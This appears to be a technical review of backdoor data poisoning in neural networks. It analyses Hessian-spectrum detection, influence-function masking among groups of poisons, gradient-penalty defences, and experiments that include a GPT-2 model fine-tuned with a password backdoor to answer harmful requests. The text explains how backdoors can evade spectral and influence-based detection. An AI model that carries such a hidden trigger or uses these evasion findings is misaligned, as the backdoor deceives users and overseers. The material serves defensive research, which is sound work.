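The abstract describes an attack in this regime as "provably spectrally undetectable". In the lay summary for the ICML conference, Granziol writes only that the warning sign is "too weak to detect". This milder wording is closer to the theorem, which gives the size of one eigenvalue at one input and shows that it tends to zero. A proof of undetectability would have to cover every test a defender could run on the spectrum.

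Granziol's appendix also equates this eigenvalue with the largest eigenvalue of the whole input Hessian, which is wrong in the near-clone regime because the second term is larger. In the row for r = 0.1, the score curves downward at about 0.9 in every direction near the top of the hill. If the defender computes the loss with the attacker's label, the residual is −0.10 and the second term adds about +0.09 to the curvature in every direction, over ten times the leading term. If the defender instead uses a true label of 0, the residual is 0.90 and the second term adds about −0.80.

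So the curvature does not vanish, but it is almost equal in all directions. No eigenvalue stands far apart, so a defender looking for an outlier would still see little. This supports a narrower version of the claim. Flatness can also be a clue. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that trained networks were unusually flat around triggered inputs and used this to pick out active triggers almost perfectly, although some other artificial patterns looked just as flat.

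### When the poisons dominate

The theorem assumes that the poisons form a tight cluster and that clean data have a negligible effect on the score and slope at the triggered input. Hayase and Oh's exact formula can be used to check the second assumption, because it includes the clean data, though it covers only one poison and no ridge penalty. The shift in the score at the triggered input equals the gap between the poison's label and the clean model's score at the poison, multiplied by a ratio. The ratio compares the triggered input with the poison, counting only the features that the clean data do not already account for. It is 1 when the two inputs are identical, so without a ridge penalty even a poison very close to clean data has its full effect at that input.

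A ridge penalty changes this. Consider an example with h = ρ = 1, where 90 clean inputs with label 0 lie at one point and nine poisons with label 1 lie at another, a distance a away. At a = 3, the score at the poisons is 0.90 and the fitted surface there is level, as Granziol's formulas predict. At a = 0.3, the nearby clean points lower the score to 0.46 and tilt the surface, so the squared slope is 1.7, although the formula for r = 0 gives zero. In this example, the formulas become accurate once the trigger moves an input about two length scales away from clean inputs with the other label.

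The tight cluster is a strong assumption too, because two different photographs with the same mark in the corner are still far apart in pixel space. Granziol therefore also applies the kernel to a network's learned features, and cites measurements from a CIFAR-10 network in which triggered images gather near the target class. But closeness in feature space does not guarantee a flat score in input space, because the slope also depends on how much the features change when the pixels change. If a small step in the input moves the features ten times as far along the remaining gap, the curvature at a feature distance of 0.1 is 0.80 instead of 0.0080.

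### Between the clean input and the triggered one

If the poisons dominate, the clean input lies well outside the hill and the triggered input lies near its top. Any continuous path between them must pass through r = h, where the leading curvature in the table is 0.298, 37 times its value at r = 0.1. More generally, a score that rises by 0.9 over a distance a must have a slope of at least 0.9/a somewhere. For a = 3, the square of that bound is 0.09. The theorem therefore does not exclude a test that follows the score from clean to triggered inputs, and its assumptions ensure that the score rises between them.

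Guo, Li and Liu (2021) apply similar reasoning in *AEVA* to faint triggers that cover a whole image. Such a trigger changes each pixel only slightly, so it works only if the model is very sensitive. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with a faint full-image watermark as the trigger. Weak random noise then made the network misclassify 67.8% of normal images, compared with 0.2% for a network trained on clean data.

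A defender who does not know the trigger still has to find the path. In Granziol's model, with S(m) = 0.9 and h = 1, the poisons give the score a slope of 0.03 at a clean input three length scales away and 0.00002 at one five length scales away. A search that starts at a clean image and tries to increase the score would have very little slope to guide it.

Guo and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for a related model that also uses a Gaussian kernel. The model scores an input by dividing its similarity to examples with the attacker's label by its similarity to all examples. The search follows the logarithm of this score, which has a usable slope even where the score is very small. They show that as the number of poisons grows without limit, the change the search finds is on average zero outside the trigger's pixels. This proves nothing about ridge regression with a few poisons, but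 it shows that a backdoor that is flat at the triggered input can still be found by a search that starts elsewhere. The detector they built on this idea uses only a network's output labels, and its overall accuracy at telling poisoned networks from clean ones was at least 86.7% across their tasks.

A defender can also start from a suspicious input and move away from it. *SCALE-UP* (2023) uses the same kind of averaging model to show that a triggered input keeps the attacker's label when all its pixel values are multiplied by the same number. The proof requires the number of poisons to approach the number of clean examples, far more than most attacks use.

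### Flat and pointed kernels

The near-clone regime relies on the Gaussian kernel being smooth at zero distance. The Laplace kernel, exp(−r/h), has a sharp peak there, and its R equals 1/h² at every distance above zero. With S(m) = 0.9, h = 1 and r = 0.1, a Laplace kernel gives a shift of 0.81 and a leading curvature of 0.66, about 80 times the Gaussian value. Moving the poison closer to the cluster would not reduce this curvature.

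Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Their infinite-width kernels resemble the Laplace kernel more than the Gaussian. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, show that for inputs scaled to the same length, the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network and the Laplace kernel yield functions of the same smoothness. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) extends the comparison to deep networks but does not settle the case where inputs differ in length. For two-layer ReLU networks, *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) proves that a tiny change to an input can change its kernel features disproportionately.

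Granziol assumes a kernel with two continuous derivatives. The ReLU kernel lacks them where two inputs coincide, which is where the near-clone argument applies. Holzmüller and Schölpple find that the kernels of networks with other common activations, including GELU, SiLU and tanh, are infinitely smooth. So whether a very wide network has the flat top depends on its activation function. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* points out that networks of finite width may differ from either limit.

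The ReLU kernel and the Laplace kernel behave differently away from the poison. Hayase and Oh compared them on a small artificial dataset with a single poison and two long parallel rows of clean points, one for each label. With the Laplace kernel, the trigger changed the prediction for just one test point, because the poison's effect faded quickly with distance. With the ReLU kernel, the trigger could change the prediction for every point in the row. Describing a backdoor as a hill around a cluster of poisons is therefore incomplete for a wide network, where a triggered input need not be a close copy of any poison.

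### A penalty on input gradients

As a remedy, Granziol proposes training the model to be less sensitive to its inputs. The training objective gets an extra term, κ/2 times the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For kernel regression, Granziol turns this into the equation (K + ρI + κG)b = y, where the matrix G collects the squared slopes of the kernel between training inputs. This equation is an approximation, because with squared error the gradient of the loss is the residual times the slope of the score, and penalizing its square would not give a linear equation for b.

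The accompanying theorem concerns the model's *effective degrees of freedom*, the trace of K(K + ρI + κG)⁻¹, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the labels that the model can fit. When ρ = 1, a pattern for which K has an eigenvalue of 9 contributes 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If κG adds 2 to the denominator, the contribution drops to 0.75. The theorem states that the total always falls as κ rises. This is correct, because the derivative is minus the trace of a product of G and a positive definite matrix, which is negative unless G is zero. The theorem also states that the training error always rises, but this calculation does not prove that, and the proof in Granziol's appendix covers a longer length scale rather than a larger κ.

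The appendix makes that switch because Granziol argues that with a Gaussian kernel, the penalty acts like an increase in h. Contrary to what the paper says, a longer length scale makes it easier for a triggered input to count as a near-clone. If r stays the same, doubling h halves r/h and divides R by 16, so the regime becomes wider.

A longer length scale can still weaken the attack by bringing clean data within range of the poisons. In the example with 90 clean inputs, nine poisons and a = 3, raising h from 1 to 10 has the same effect on the scores as shrinking the trigger to 0.3. The score at the poisons falls from 0.90 to 0.46, below the midpoint between the two labels, so the attack fails. The longer length scale also blurs real differences between classes if they are no larger than the trigger. In linear regression, by contrast, the penalty only increases the ridge penalty, which does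 not reliably protect against the attack.

The penalty has little effect at the poisons themselves, because the slope is close to zero at the centre of the cluster, and so is the residual once the model has fitted the poisons well. The penalty can affect the backdoor only through the slopes at other training inputs.

According to a second theorem, training on the penalised objective never increases the average squared input gradient along any direction, and under an extra condition shrinks it exponentially. The proof covers only the part of training that comes from the penalty and omits the part that fits the data. The theorem cannot hold for the full objective. If it did, a model that starts with a constant score, and so has no input gradient, could never develop one and would never learn anything.

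The capacity theorem covers only one penalty, so it does not establish Granziol's conclusion that no defence can eliminate poisoning without giving up some of the model's capacity. Stronger penalties reduced both clean accuracy and attack success in the CIFAR experiments, but a defender who found and deleted the poisons could train the same model at full capacity.

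## Theory: why influence can miss a poison that belongs to a group

To find and delete the poisons, a defender needs a score for every training point, and influence is an obvious candidate. Cook and other statisticians developed the method in the 1970s for small regressions, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. Influence can miss backdoor poisons because attackers rarely plant just one. When many similar poisons train the model to give the same response, each can score close to zero even though together they produce the whole backdoor.

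### The influence formula

Let L(w) be the total training loss at weights w, including any penalty, and suppose training has reached a minimum ŵ, where the gradient of L is zero. Change the weight of training point i from 1 to 1 + ε, and let Δ be the resulting shift of the minimum. The gradient is zero at the new minimum too:

∇L(ŵ + Δ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(ŵ + Δ) = 0.

For a small change, the first term is about HΔ, where H is the weight Hessian over all training data. The second is about εgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the point's own loss at ŵ. (This ignores a term that contains the product of ε and Δ, both of which are small.) Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹gᵢ. Deleting the point means setting ε to −1, so any output f of the model changes by about

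∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ.

Koh and Liang average the loss over the n training points rather than sum it, so their ε for a deletion is −1/n, but the result is the same. The gradient gᵢ measures how much the training point's loss changes with each weight, and ∇f measures how much the output changes with each weight. The inverse Hessian between them shrinks the point's effect in directions where changing the weights would raise the loss on many other examples, and enlarges it where the change would raise the loss on few.

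A defender can solve for the vector H⁻¹∇f once, without computing H⁻¹ itself, and then take its dot product with the gradient of each training point. These products rank the whole training set by estimated influence on one suspicious output.

### Leverage, residual and the exact effect of a deletion

Ridge regression minimises ½Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + ½ρ|w|². The gradient gᵢ is then −eᵢxᵢ, where eᵢ is the point's residual, and H is Σxᵢxᵢᵀ + ρI. The *leverage* of a point is

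qᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ,

which is how far the model's prediction for that point moves when its label moves by 1. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when neither the other points nor the penalty constrain the fit there.

For this model one can keep the term that the influence formula ignores. Subtracting the equations for the minimum with and without the point gives (H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)Δ = −eᵢxᵢ. Since (H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)H⁻¹xᵢ equals (1 − qᵢ)xᵢ, the exact leave-one-out change in the prediction for an input x is

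−eᵢ(xᵀH⁻¹xᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ).

The influence formula gives the same expression without the divisor. The training points' leverages add up to at most the number of features, so their average is at most γ, which is 0.013 for the handwritten digits. For an ordinary point in a large dataset, the divisor is close to 1, so influence is a good estimate of the leave-one-out effect.

### Twenty identical poisons

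Suppose an attacker adds m identical poisons with label 1, each of length 1 along a direction v in which the clean data have no component, and let ρ be 1. The weight w along v minimises ½m(1 − w)² + ½w², so the response to the trigger is m/(1 + m), the same as the gain S(m) when k and ρ are 1. The middle columns show how much the response falls after deleting one poison, first as an influence estimate and then as the value from retraining.

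| Poisons m | Response to the trigger | Residual of each poison | Influence estimate for one | Leave-one-out effect of one | Sum of leave-one-out effects as a share of the group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 | 1% |

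A lone poison has a leave-one-out effect of 0.5. When there are 20 poisons, deleting one lowers the response by 0.0024, from 0.952 to 0.950. Deleting all 20 lowers it by 0.952, which is 400 times as much. The 20 individual effects add up to 0.048, or 5% of the group effect.

This is masking, and it comes from low residuals. At the minimum, the poisons' pull along v balances the pull of the penalty, so their residuals add up to ρ times the weight along v. That sum never exceeds 1 here, however many poisons there are, so each of the m poisons has a residual of about 1/m. A training point that the model fits well has almost no pull on the weights. Leverage falls as well, because the other copies also help determine the prediction. With 20 poisons, the residual and the leverage are both 1/21, so the influence estimate, which is their product, is 0.0023.

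When the poisons are identical and the loss is squared error, the influence estimates add up to exactly a fraction 1 − s of the group effect, where s is the model's response to the trigger. This fraction shrinks as the model learns the backdoor more completely. Leave-one-out retraining would not solve this, even if a defender could do it for every image in CIFAR-10, because deleting one poison does have that small an effect.

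The influence estimate can also miss a single poison when its residual is low, though retraining without the poison still reveals it. With one poison and a ρ of 0.01, the response is 0.99, and deleting the poison removes all of it. But the residual is only 0.0099, so influence predicts a fall of 0.0098. The estimate is about 100 times too small because it omits the divisor 1 − qᵢ, which is also 0.0099 here.

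Masking is weaker with the logistic loss that classifiers commonly use. The log-odds for the attacker's label keep growing as the attacker adds copies, so deleting one copy still lowers them. With 20 poisons and a ρ of 1, the log-odds are 2.13, and deleting one poison lowers them by 0.038. The effects of deleting each poison alone add up to about 35% of the effect of deleting all 20 together.

### Influence before and after the model learns the backdoor

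Influence measures the slope at the current fit and extends it in a straight line. Suppose the 20 poisons all have weight t instead of 1. The response is 20t/(1 + 20t), which rises from 0 at t = 0 to 0.67 at t = 0.1, then only to 0.95 at t = 1. The slope is 20 at t = 0 but 0.045 at t = 1. A straight line from t = 1 therefore predicts that deleting all the poisons would lower the response by only 0.045, when it would actually fall to 0.

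*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) computes influence at the steep end, where the model gives the poisons no weight. It adds up the influence of all the poisons on the loss for triggered test inputs. This sum measures how quickly a clean model would learn the backdoor. In the paper's experiments, models learned the backdoor faster when there were more poisons, the trigger was larger or the classifier was more complex. The method requires knowing which points are poisons, so it can assess a model's vulnerability to a simulated attack but cannot find poisons in a suspect dataset.

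Cinà and colleagues also found settings with fairly strong regularisation in which classifiers stayed accurate on clean data and backdoors failed. Granziol and Flynn found no such protection in their regression with random labels. When the labels are learnable, a trigger has to outweigh evidence from thousands of clean examples, and a penalty weakens a direction supported by 20 points far more than one supported by thousands. Raising ρ to 100 in the worked example lowers the response from 0.95 to 0.17. It also reduces the masking, since the effects of the individual points then add up to 84% of the group effect.

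### Rare but honest examples

High influence does not prove poisoning either. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. They first removed 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left four children under 10 in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. On one of these errors, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The four records were accurate, and their influence was high because the model had almost no other data on children.

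The same happens in the worked example if one honest record has a label of 1 and a feature that no other record has. Its residual and leverage are both 0.5, so its estimated effect on its own prediction is 0.25, about 110 times the estimate for each of the 20 poisons. A defender who deleted the highest-scoring points would delete this record first, leaving the model with no training data on that feature.

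Besides assuming that the effects of points add up, influence-based detection assumes that the model has finished training, that its Hessian is invertible, and that deleting points changes the weights only slightly. It also requires a suitable output to explain and poisons that affect the model through something that clean points do not. All of these assumptions are less reliable for neural networks.

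### A converged model and an invertible Hessian

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers often stop training a network before then. Deleting a point and continuing to train then mixes the effects of the deletion and the extra training. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, encountered this problem on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. When they trained a network for two more passes through the data without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can hide the effect of a single photograph. For the two test images they examined, the correlation between the predicted effects and those measured by retraining was below 0.15.

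Their results on smaller datasets were mixed. For the digit with the highest test loss, the correlation was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the rank correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. In the small digit network, rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test point. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined such experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and described the reason for the fragility as still unclear.

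In the small digit network, influence estimates matched the results of retraining well for the 100 training points with the highest scores, but much less well for points at the 30th percentile. Masked poisons have low scores, so they may fall in the part of the ranking where the estimates are least reliable.

Large networks have many directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss. The Hessian then has zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse and the classical formula is undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue before inverting. Researchers often also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses both. Koh and Liang used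 damping on a small digit network that had not converged, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss.

Damping makes the formula usable but doesn't remove masking. In the worked example, the rare honest record scores 110 times as high as a poison. A damping constant of 10 reduces this ratio to 27, because damping has more effect where the curvature is low. Even with unlimited damping, the honest record would still score about 10 times as high, which is the ratio of the two residuals.

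### What influence estimates in a network

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) responds to the evidence of fragility by arguing that retraining is the wrong standard. Bae, Ng and colleagues divide the mismatch between influence and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from fresh weights, while influence starts from the trained ones. Second, damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Third, incomplete training adds the confusion seen on ImageNet. The last two parts are genuine errors, from the straight-line approximation and from solving the equations inexactly. The first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch in their experiments.

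Bae and colleagues therefore compare influence with the *proximal Bregman response function*, the result of further training that raises the loss on one chosen point while penalties keep the weights and the predictions on the training set close to their current values. For a network with two hidden layers trained on digits, influence had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, 0.22 with those of retraining from the current weights, and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response function. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. They conclude that influence accurately estimates a different quantity from the one people usually assume, and that it can still identify influential or mislabelled examples.

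This reply is less reassuring for a defender looking for a group of poisons, because the method is designed to preserve predictions on a training set that includes the other poisons. In the worked example, the new standard gives exactly the leave-one-out effect of 0.0024, as it does for any ridge regression with damping equal to the penalty. That effect is small, so estimating it more accurately does not help the defender.

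### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid computing the inverse Hessian in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Their method starts from the trained weights and takes many small training steps with random noise, while a penalty keeps the weights close to where they started. At each step it records the loss on every training point and on the query, the example whose output the defender wants to explain. The Bayesian influence of a training point is minus the covariance between its loss and the query's loss across these steps. If random changes to the weights tend to raise and lower both losses together, counting the training point more heavily in training should lower the query's loss.

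Flat directions no longer cause a division by zero, and the method works for any differentiable model. EK-FAC, a common approximation to the inverse Hessian, covers only certain types of layer and has errors that more data cannot remove. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of their measure is the damped influence formula. The measure also captures some effects that the straight-line approximation misses. They report that it predicts the results of retraining as well as the best earlier methods.

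Sampling can also bias the estimate, because the noisy steps may explore the region around the trained weights unevenly. There is also no rigorous way to choose the amount of noise or the strength of the extra penalty, though both are part of the quantity's definition. Kreer and colleagues report that their results were stable across a wide range of settings.

In the worked example with 20 poisons, the ideal samples have mean 0.952 and variance 1/21 along v. The covariance between one poison's loss and the response to the trigger is −1/441, so Bayesian influence gives the same 0.0023 as the classical formula. Sampling removes the need to compute an inverse, but the masking remains.

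Kreer and colleagues also use a normalised version, which replaces the covariance with a correlation and is more promising. A poison and the bare trigger with the attacker's label have the same loss at every setting of the weights, so their correlation is 1, however small the residual. A clean point with no component along v has a correlation of zero with both. Correlation measures whether two examples depend on the same weights, regardless of how much either one contributes. Real triggered photographs also contain ordinary content, which would lower their correlation with the poisons and raise it with clean images.

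### Estimating the effect of a group

The simplest way to score a group is to add up the influence of its points. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regressions on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training points. They chose groups whose removal should change the model a lot, such as points that shared a feature or had similar gradients. The sums were often far from the actual effects, and mostly too small. But ranking the groups by these sums gave nearly the same order as ranking them by actual effect, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

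This is good evidence for natural groups, but it may not carry over to poisons, for two reasons. Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples in which influence predicts an effect with the wrong sign, or ranks the groups in badly the wrong order even though each group consists of copies of one point. They also derived a correction for identical copies, which is exact for squared error. In the worked example, it divides the summed influence of 0.045 by 1 − 20/21, which gives the true effect of 0.952. The correction is large when few other points remain in the direction of the deleted ones, which is almost exactly what happens when a trigger lies in a direction that the clean data do not use.

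Correcting for the curvature lost when the group is removed also works in more general cases. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the next term of the expansion and report better agreement with retraining in linear models. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, divide the group into clusters and adjust the weight of each cluster's contribution. Their estimates came closer to the proximal Bregman response than plain sums did, but they tested random groups, which are less likely to contain points that mask one another. They warn that a sum near zero can mean either that every member has a weak effect or that large effects cancel. With poisons, each effect may also be weak only because the other poisons remain.

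All of these corrections start from a known group. A training set of 60,000 examples contains about 10⁷⁷ groups of 20, so a defender cannot try them all. Basu, You and Feizi instead use optimisation to choose an influential group for a given test example. A defender can also group examples by who supplied them, as Koh and colleagues did with sentence pairs written by paid workers. The 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker were predicted to lower accuracy, and retraining without them confirmed that they did. An attacker who submits poisons through many accounts would avoid this kind of grouping.

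### A suitable output to explain

Once someone has seen an input trigger the backdoor, the natural output to explain is the model's score for the attacker's label on that input. In the worked example, all 20 poisons then rank highest despite the masking, each with an influence of 0.0023, because the clean record with a rare feature has no influence on the response to the trigger.

On a real triggered photograph, clean images also influence the prediction because they affect how the model processes the rest of the picture. For example, a clean image with a residual of 0.5 in a direction where the curvature is 100 has an influence of about 0.005, twice that of a poison. Whether the poisons still rank highest depends on how well the model fits them and on how many clean images resemble the photograph.

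A defender who has no bad output can instead measure each training point's influence on its own loss, known as *self-influence*. Koh and Liang tested this measure on 4,147 emails after randomly flipping 10% of the spam labels. Checking the emails in order of self-influence uncovered the wrong labels faster than checking them at random or highest loss first. The flipped labels were scattered through the data, so correctly labelled emails conflicted with them and their residuals stayed high.

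Poisons that share a trigger reinforce one another instead, and self-influence is especially bad at finding them. In ridge regression, self-influence equals the squared residual times the leverage. In the worked example, this is (1/21)³ for each of the 20 poisons and (1/2)³ for the rare honest record, so the honest record scores more than 1,000 times higher than each poison, when it should score lower.

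### A mechanism that honest points do not use

Even a good output helps only if the poisons affect it differently from clean points. Suppose clean images also vary along v, and their squared values along v add up to 19. They act like an additional penalty and reduce the response to the trigger to 0.5. Each poison's leave-one-out effect rises about fivefold, to 0.013, so there is less masking. But the clean images now influence the response too, and those with large residuals in the attacker's favour can score as highly as the poisons. Choosing a common direction instead of an unused one therefore weakens the backdoor and reduces masking, but makes the poisons harder to tell from clean data.

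Lyons Keenan and colleagues use this assumption to test new inputs by measuring the Bayesian influence between an input and the trusted examples. This is approximately a product of two gradients with the inverse of a damped Hessian between them, as in the classical formula, but the Hessian covers only the trusted data. If normal behaviour depends on the Hessian's steep directions and the backdoor on its flat ones, the product is close to zero.

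In this test, low influence is the warning sign because it means no trusted example helps to explain the output. Masking does not interfere because the comparison leaves out the poisons. However, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the test also flags inputs from outside the training distribution, so it could still flag an unusual but harmless image.

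## Experiments: curvature in poisoned neural networks

A small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values has an input Hessian with 3,072 rows and columns. To avoid computing every entry, researchers multiply the Hessian by a series of vectors, average the results over many images, and recover the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors after about ten rounds. Each eigenvector has one entry per pixel value, so they can display it as an image and look for the trigger. Most of the evidence on whether poisoned networks have the predicted outlier comes from two papers by one research group, one by Granziol and Flynn and the other by Granziol alone.

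### Handwritten digits

Granziol and Flynn put a two-by-two mark in the bottom right corner of 10% of the digits other than 0 and relabelled those digits as 0. A softmax regression trained on the poisoned data classified 87.75% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 88.24% for a model trained without poisons. On digits that both models got right, the attack succeeded 79.8% of the time.

The mark was clearly visible in the top eigenvector of the poisoned model's input Hessian. The second eigenvector looked the same as the clean model's first, so the poison had added a new direction ahead of the existing ones, as the theory predicts for a trigger that does not overlap with them. Granziol and Flynn also used the top eigenvector to repair inputs. When they blurred each triggered digit around the pixels corresponding to the eigenvector's ten largest entries, the poisoned model gave 86.8%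 of the digits the label the clean model would have given. Blurring did not reduce accuracy on digits that the poisoned model already classified correctly.

This was an easy case. The corner pixels are nearly always dark in clean digits, and a tenth of the images is a large dose of poison. A softmax regression also leaves many digits in doubt, which matters because of how the average over images works. With two classes, the input Hessian at one image is

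p(1 − p)bbᵀ,

where p is the probability of one class and b is the difference between the two classes' weights. An image with p = 0.5 contributes 0.25 times bbᵀ, while one with p = 0.9999 contributes 0.0001 times bbᵀ, or 2,500 times less. The average therefore depends mostly on images the model is unsure about. A deep network that has fitted nearly all its training images has few of these, which may be one reason why its spectrum is harder to read.

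### The attack works before the trigger is visible

Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. As they lowered the poison fraction, the gap between the top eigenvalue and the rest closed, and the top eigenvector stopped resembling the trigger. Both happened at poison fractions well above the level at which the attack stopped working.

The attack needed very few poisoned images. One set of runs had a clean accuracy of about 70%, which suggests that it used CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. In these runs, the attack succeeded 89.8% of the time with θ at 1%, 69.8% at 0.1%, and 51.0% at 0.03%, which is about 15 images out of 50,000. With about five images, success fell to 2.1%.

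Granziol and Flynn saw the same pattern on ImageNet with an 18-layer network, though the trigger's outline in the eigenvector was less precise than on CIFAR. It disappeared at a poison fraction about 30 times lower. Since ImageNet has about 24 times as many training images, the number of poisons at which it disappeared was nearly the same in both datasets. That would fit the theoretical result that the number of poisons matters more than their share when clean data hardly use the trigger's direction. But the two experiments also used different networks and image sizes.

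Granziol measured the lag in more detail, using an L-shaped mark as the trigger and poison fractions from 0.1% to 3%. The overlap between the top eigenvector and the trigger was measured by their squared cosine, which is 1 when they match and about 0.0003 for a random direction. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack became effective at poison fractions too low to produce a noticeable overlap.

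In the main runs, the training code selected the images to poison again on each pass through the data. At a poison fraction of 1%, about 60% of the images outside the target class would carry the trigger at least once in 90 passes. An attacker would need to control the training process to do this, which takes more power than planting a fixed 1% of the examples. Granziol also tested a fixed set of poisons and found a similar lag, with slightly lower attack success.

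The lag does not show which mechanism hides the trigger, because the outlier threshold in linear regression and the near-clone regime in kernel regression can both produce such a lag.

### The trigger moves between eigenvectors

More poison does not always make the trigger easier to see. In one group of CIFAR-10 runs, Granziol and Flynn found the outlier at a poison fraction of 1% but not at 3%, and could not explain why. Granziol later saw a similar effect at high poison fractions, where the trigger's overlap with the top eigenvector collapsed although the attack still worked. The trigger often overlapped most with a later eigenvector instead. The table shows which eigenvector had the largest overlap in each CIFAR-10 run with fixed poisons; κ is the strength of the gradient penalty.

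| κ | Poison fraction | Largest overlap with the trigger | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | first |
| 0 | 2% | 0.38 | second |
| 0 | 3% | 0.50 | first |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.67 | third |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.79 | second |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.94 | second |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.95 | first |

A defender who displayed only the first eigenvector would have missed the best match in four of the seven runs. The penalty also made the remaining backdoor easier to see, with an overlap of 0.94 instead of 0.50 at a poison fraction of 1%.

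Granziol describes the trigger as rotating through the eigenvectors, but without the penalty it moves from the first to the second and back, which could be chance variation between runs. When two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the matrix can swap or mix their eigenvectors. Granziol and Flynn had already seen the trigger spread out in this way on CIFAR-100 with 30% poison, where traces of it remained in the fifteenth eigenvector. The sum of the squared overlaps with the first ten or fifteen eigenvectors would be a steadier measure, because mixing among them would not change it.

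A network can also respond to patterns that the attacker never planted. Granziol and Flynn trained one network with the trigger in a single colour channel, where it succeeded 98.2% of the time. The same shape succeeded 88.6% of the time in the second channel alone and 64.7% in the third. When Granziol trained with random crops and flips, the trigger sometimes appeared in the top eigenvector at a different position from the real one. The published code adds the trigger after cropping and flipping, so these steps did not move it. An overlap computed with the trigger in its original position would miss one that appeared elsewhere in the eigenvector.

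Measuring the overlap requires knowing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it has to spot something suspicious in the eigenvectors by eye, and neither paper measures how often this would raise a false alarm on a clean network. The experiments therefore show that a trace exists in some networks, which isn't enough for a working detector.

### A warping trigger

Nearly all these tests used a small mark that is the same in every poisoned image. Granziol also tried a trigger that bends the image slightly. The bend is hard to see and changes each image differently, so no single direction v describes the change.

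The top eigenvector nevertheless contained a grid pattern at a poison fraction of only 0.1%. The grid disappeared once a strong gradient penalty stopped the attack from working. Granziol notes that this trigger is harder to see but easier to find in the spectrum, but calls this observation anecdotal. The observation fits Guo and colleagues' point that faint triggers work only on very sensitive networks. New images were also poisoned on each pass in these runs, so about 9% of the images outside the target class would have been poisoned at least once.

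### A password in a small language model

Granziol and Flynn's only test on text used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it to answer harmful requests containing a password and refuse the same requests without it. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the password, a far larger share of poison than in the image experiments.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Granziol and Flynn ranked all the tokens by their size in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian. In a model without the backdoor, the five tokens of the password ranked between about 30,000th and 49,000th. In the poisoned model, they ranked between 57th and 97th, and their size was roughly ten thousand times larger.

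The largest entry in the eigenvector was still about 40 times the largest for any piece of the password. A defender reading down the list would meet more than 50 other tokens before reaching the first piece, and nothing would show which tokens belonged together. Some of the top tokens look like words from the harmful answers, so the eigenvector may reflect the answers the model learned more than the password that triggers them. Granziol and Flynn call this a toy experiment and leave the strength of the other tokens to future work.

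### Are triggered images near-clones?

Granziol's explanation for hidden backdoors requires triggered inputs to lie very close to the poisons. As evidence, the paper gives distances between image features in a CIFAR-10 network with 1% poison. Without the trigger, the averages of the nine other classes were 5.1 to 6.2 from the average of the target class. With the trigger, these distances fell to 1.1–1.8, and the spread within each class fell from 1.8–2.6 to 1.0–1.7.

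Triggered images clearly gather near the target class, but any working backdoor would cause this. The network computes its label from these features, so it has to move a triggered image towards the target class to change the label. The table would probably look much the same for a backdoor with a visible outlier.

The theory also concerns the distance from a triggered image to the poisons, while the table gives distances to the average of clean images in the target class. The spread allows a rough estimate of the distance to the poisons. If the spread is 1.0, two triggered images are typically about 1.4 apart, or a quarter of the distance between classes. If the kernel's length scale equals the distance between classes, the leading curvature at a quarter of a length scale is about one-sixth of its value at a full length scale, which is still far from zero. Nobody has measured the right length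 scale for this network, and Granziol notes that the effect of the remaining spread on the theory is unknown.

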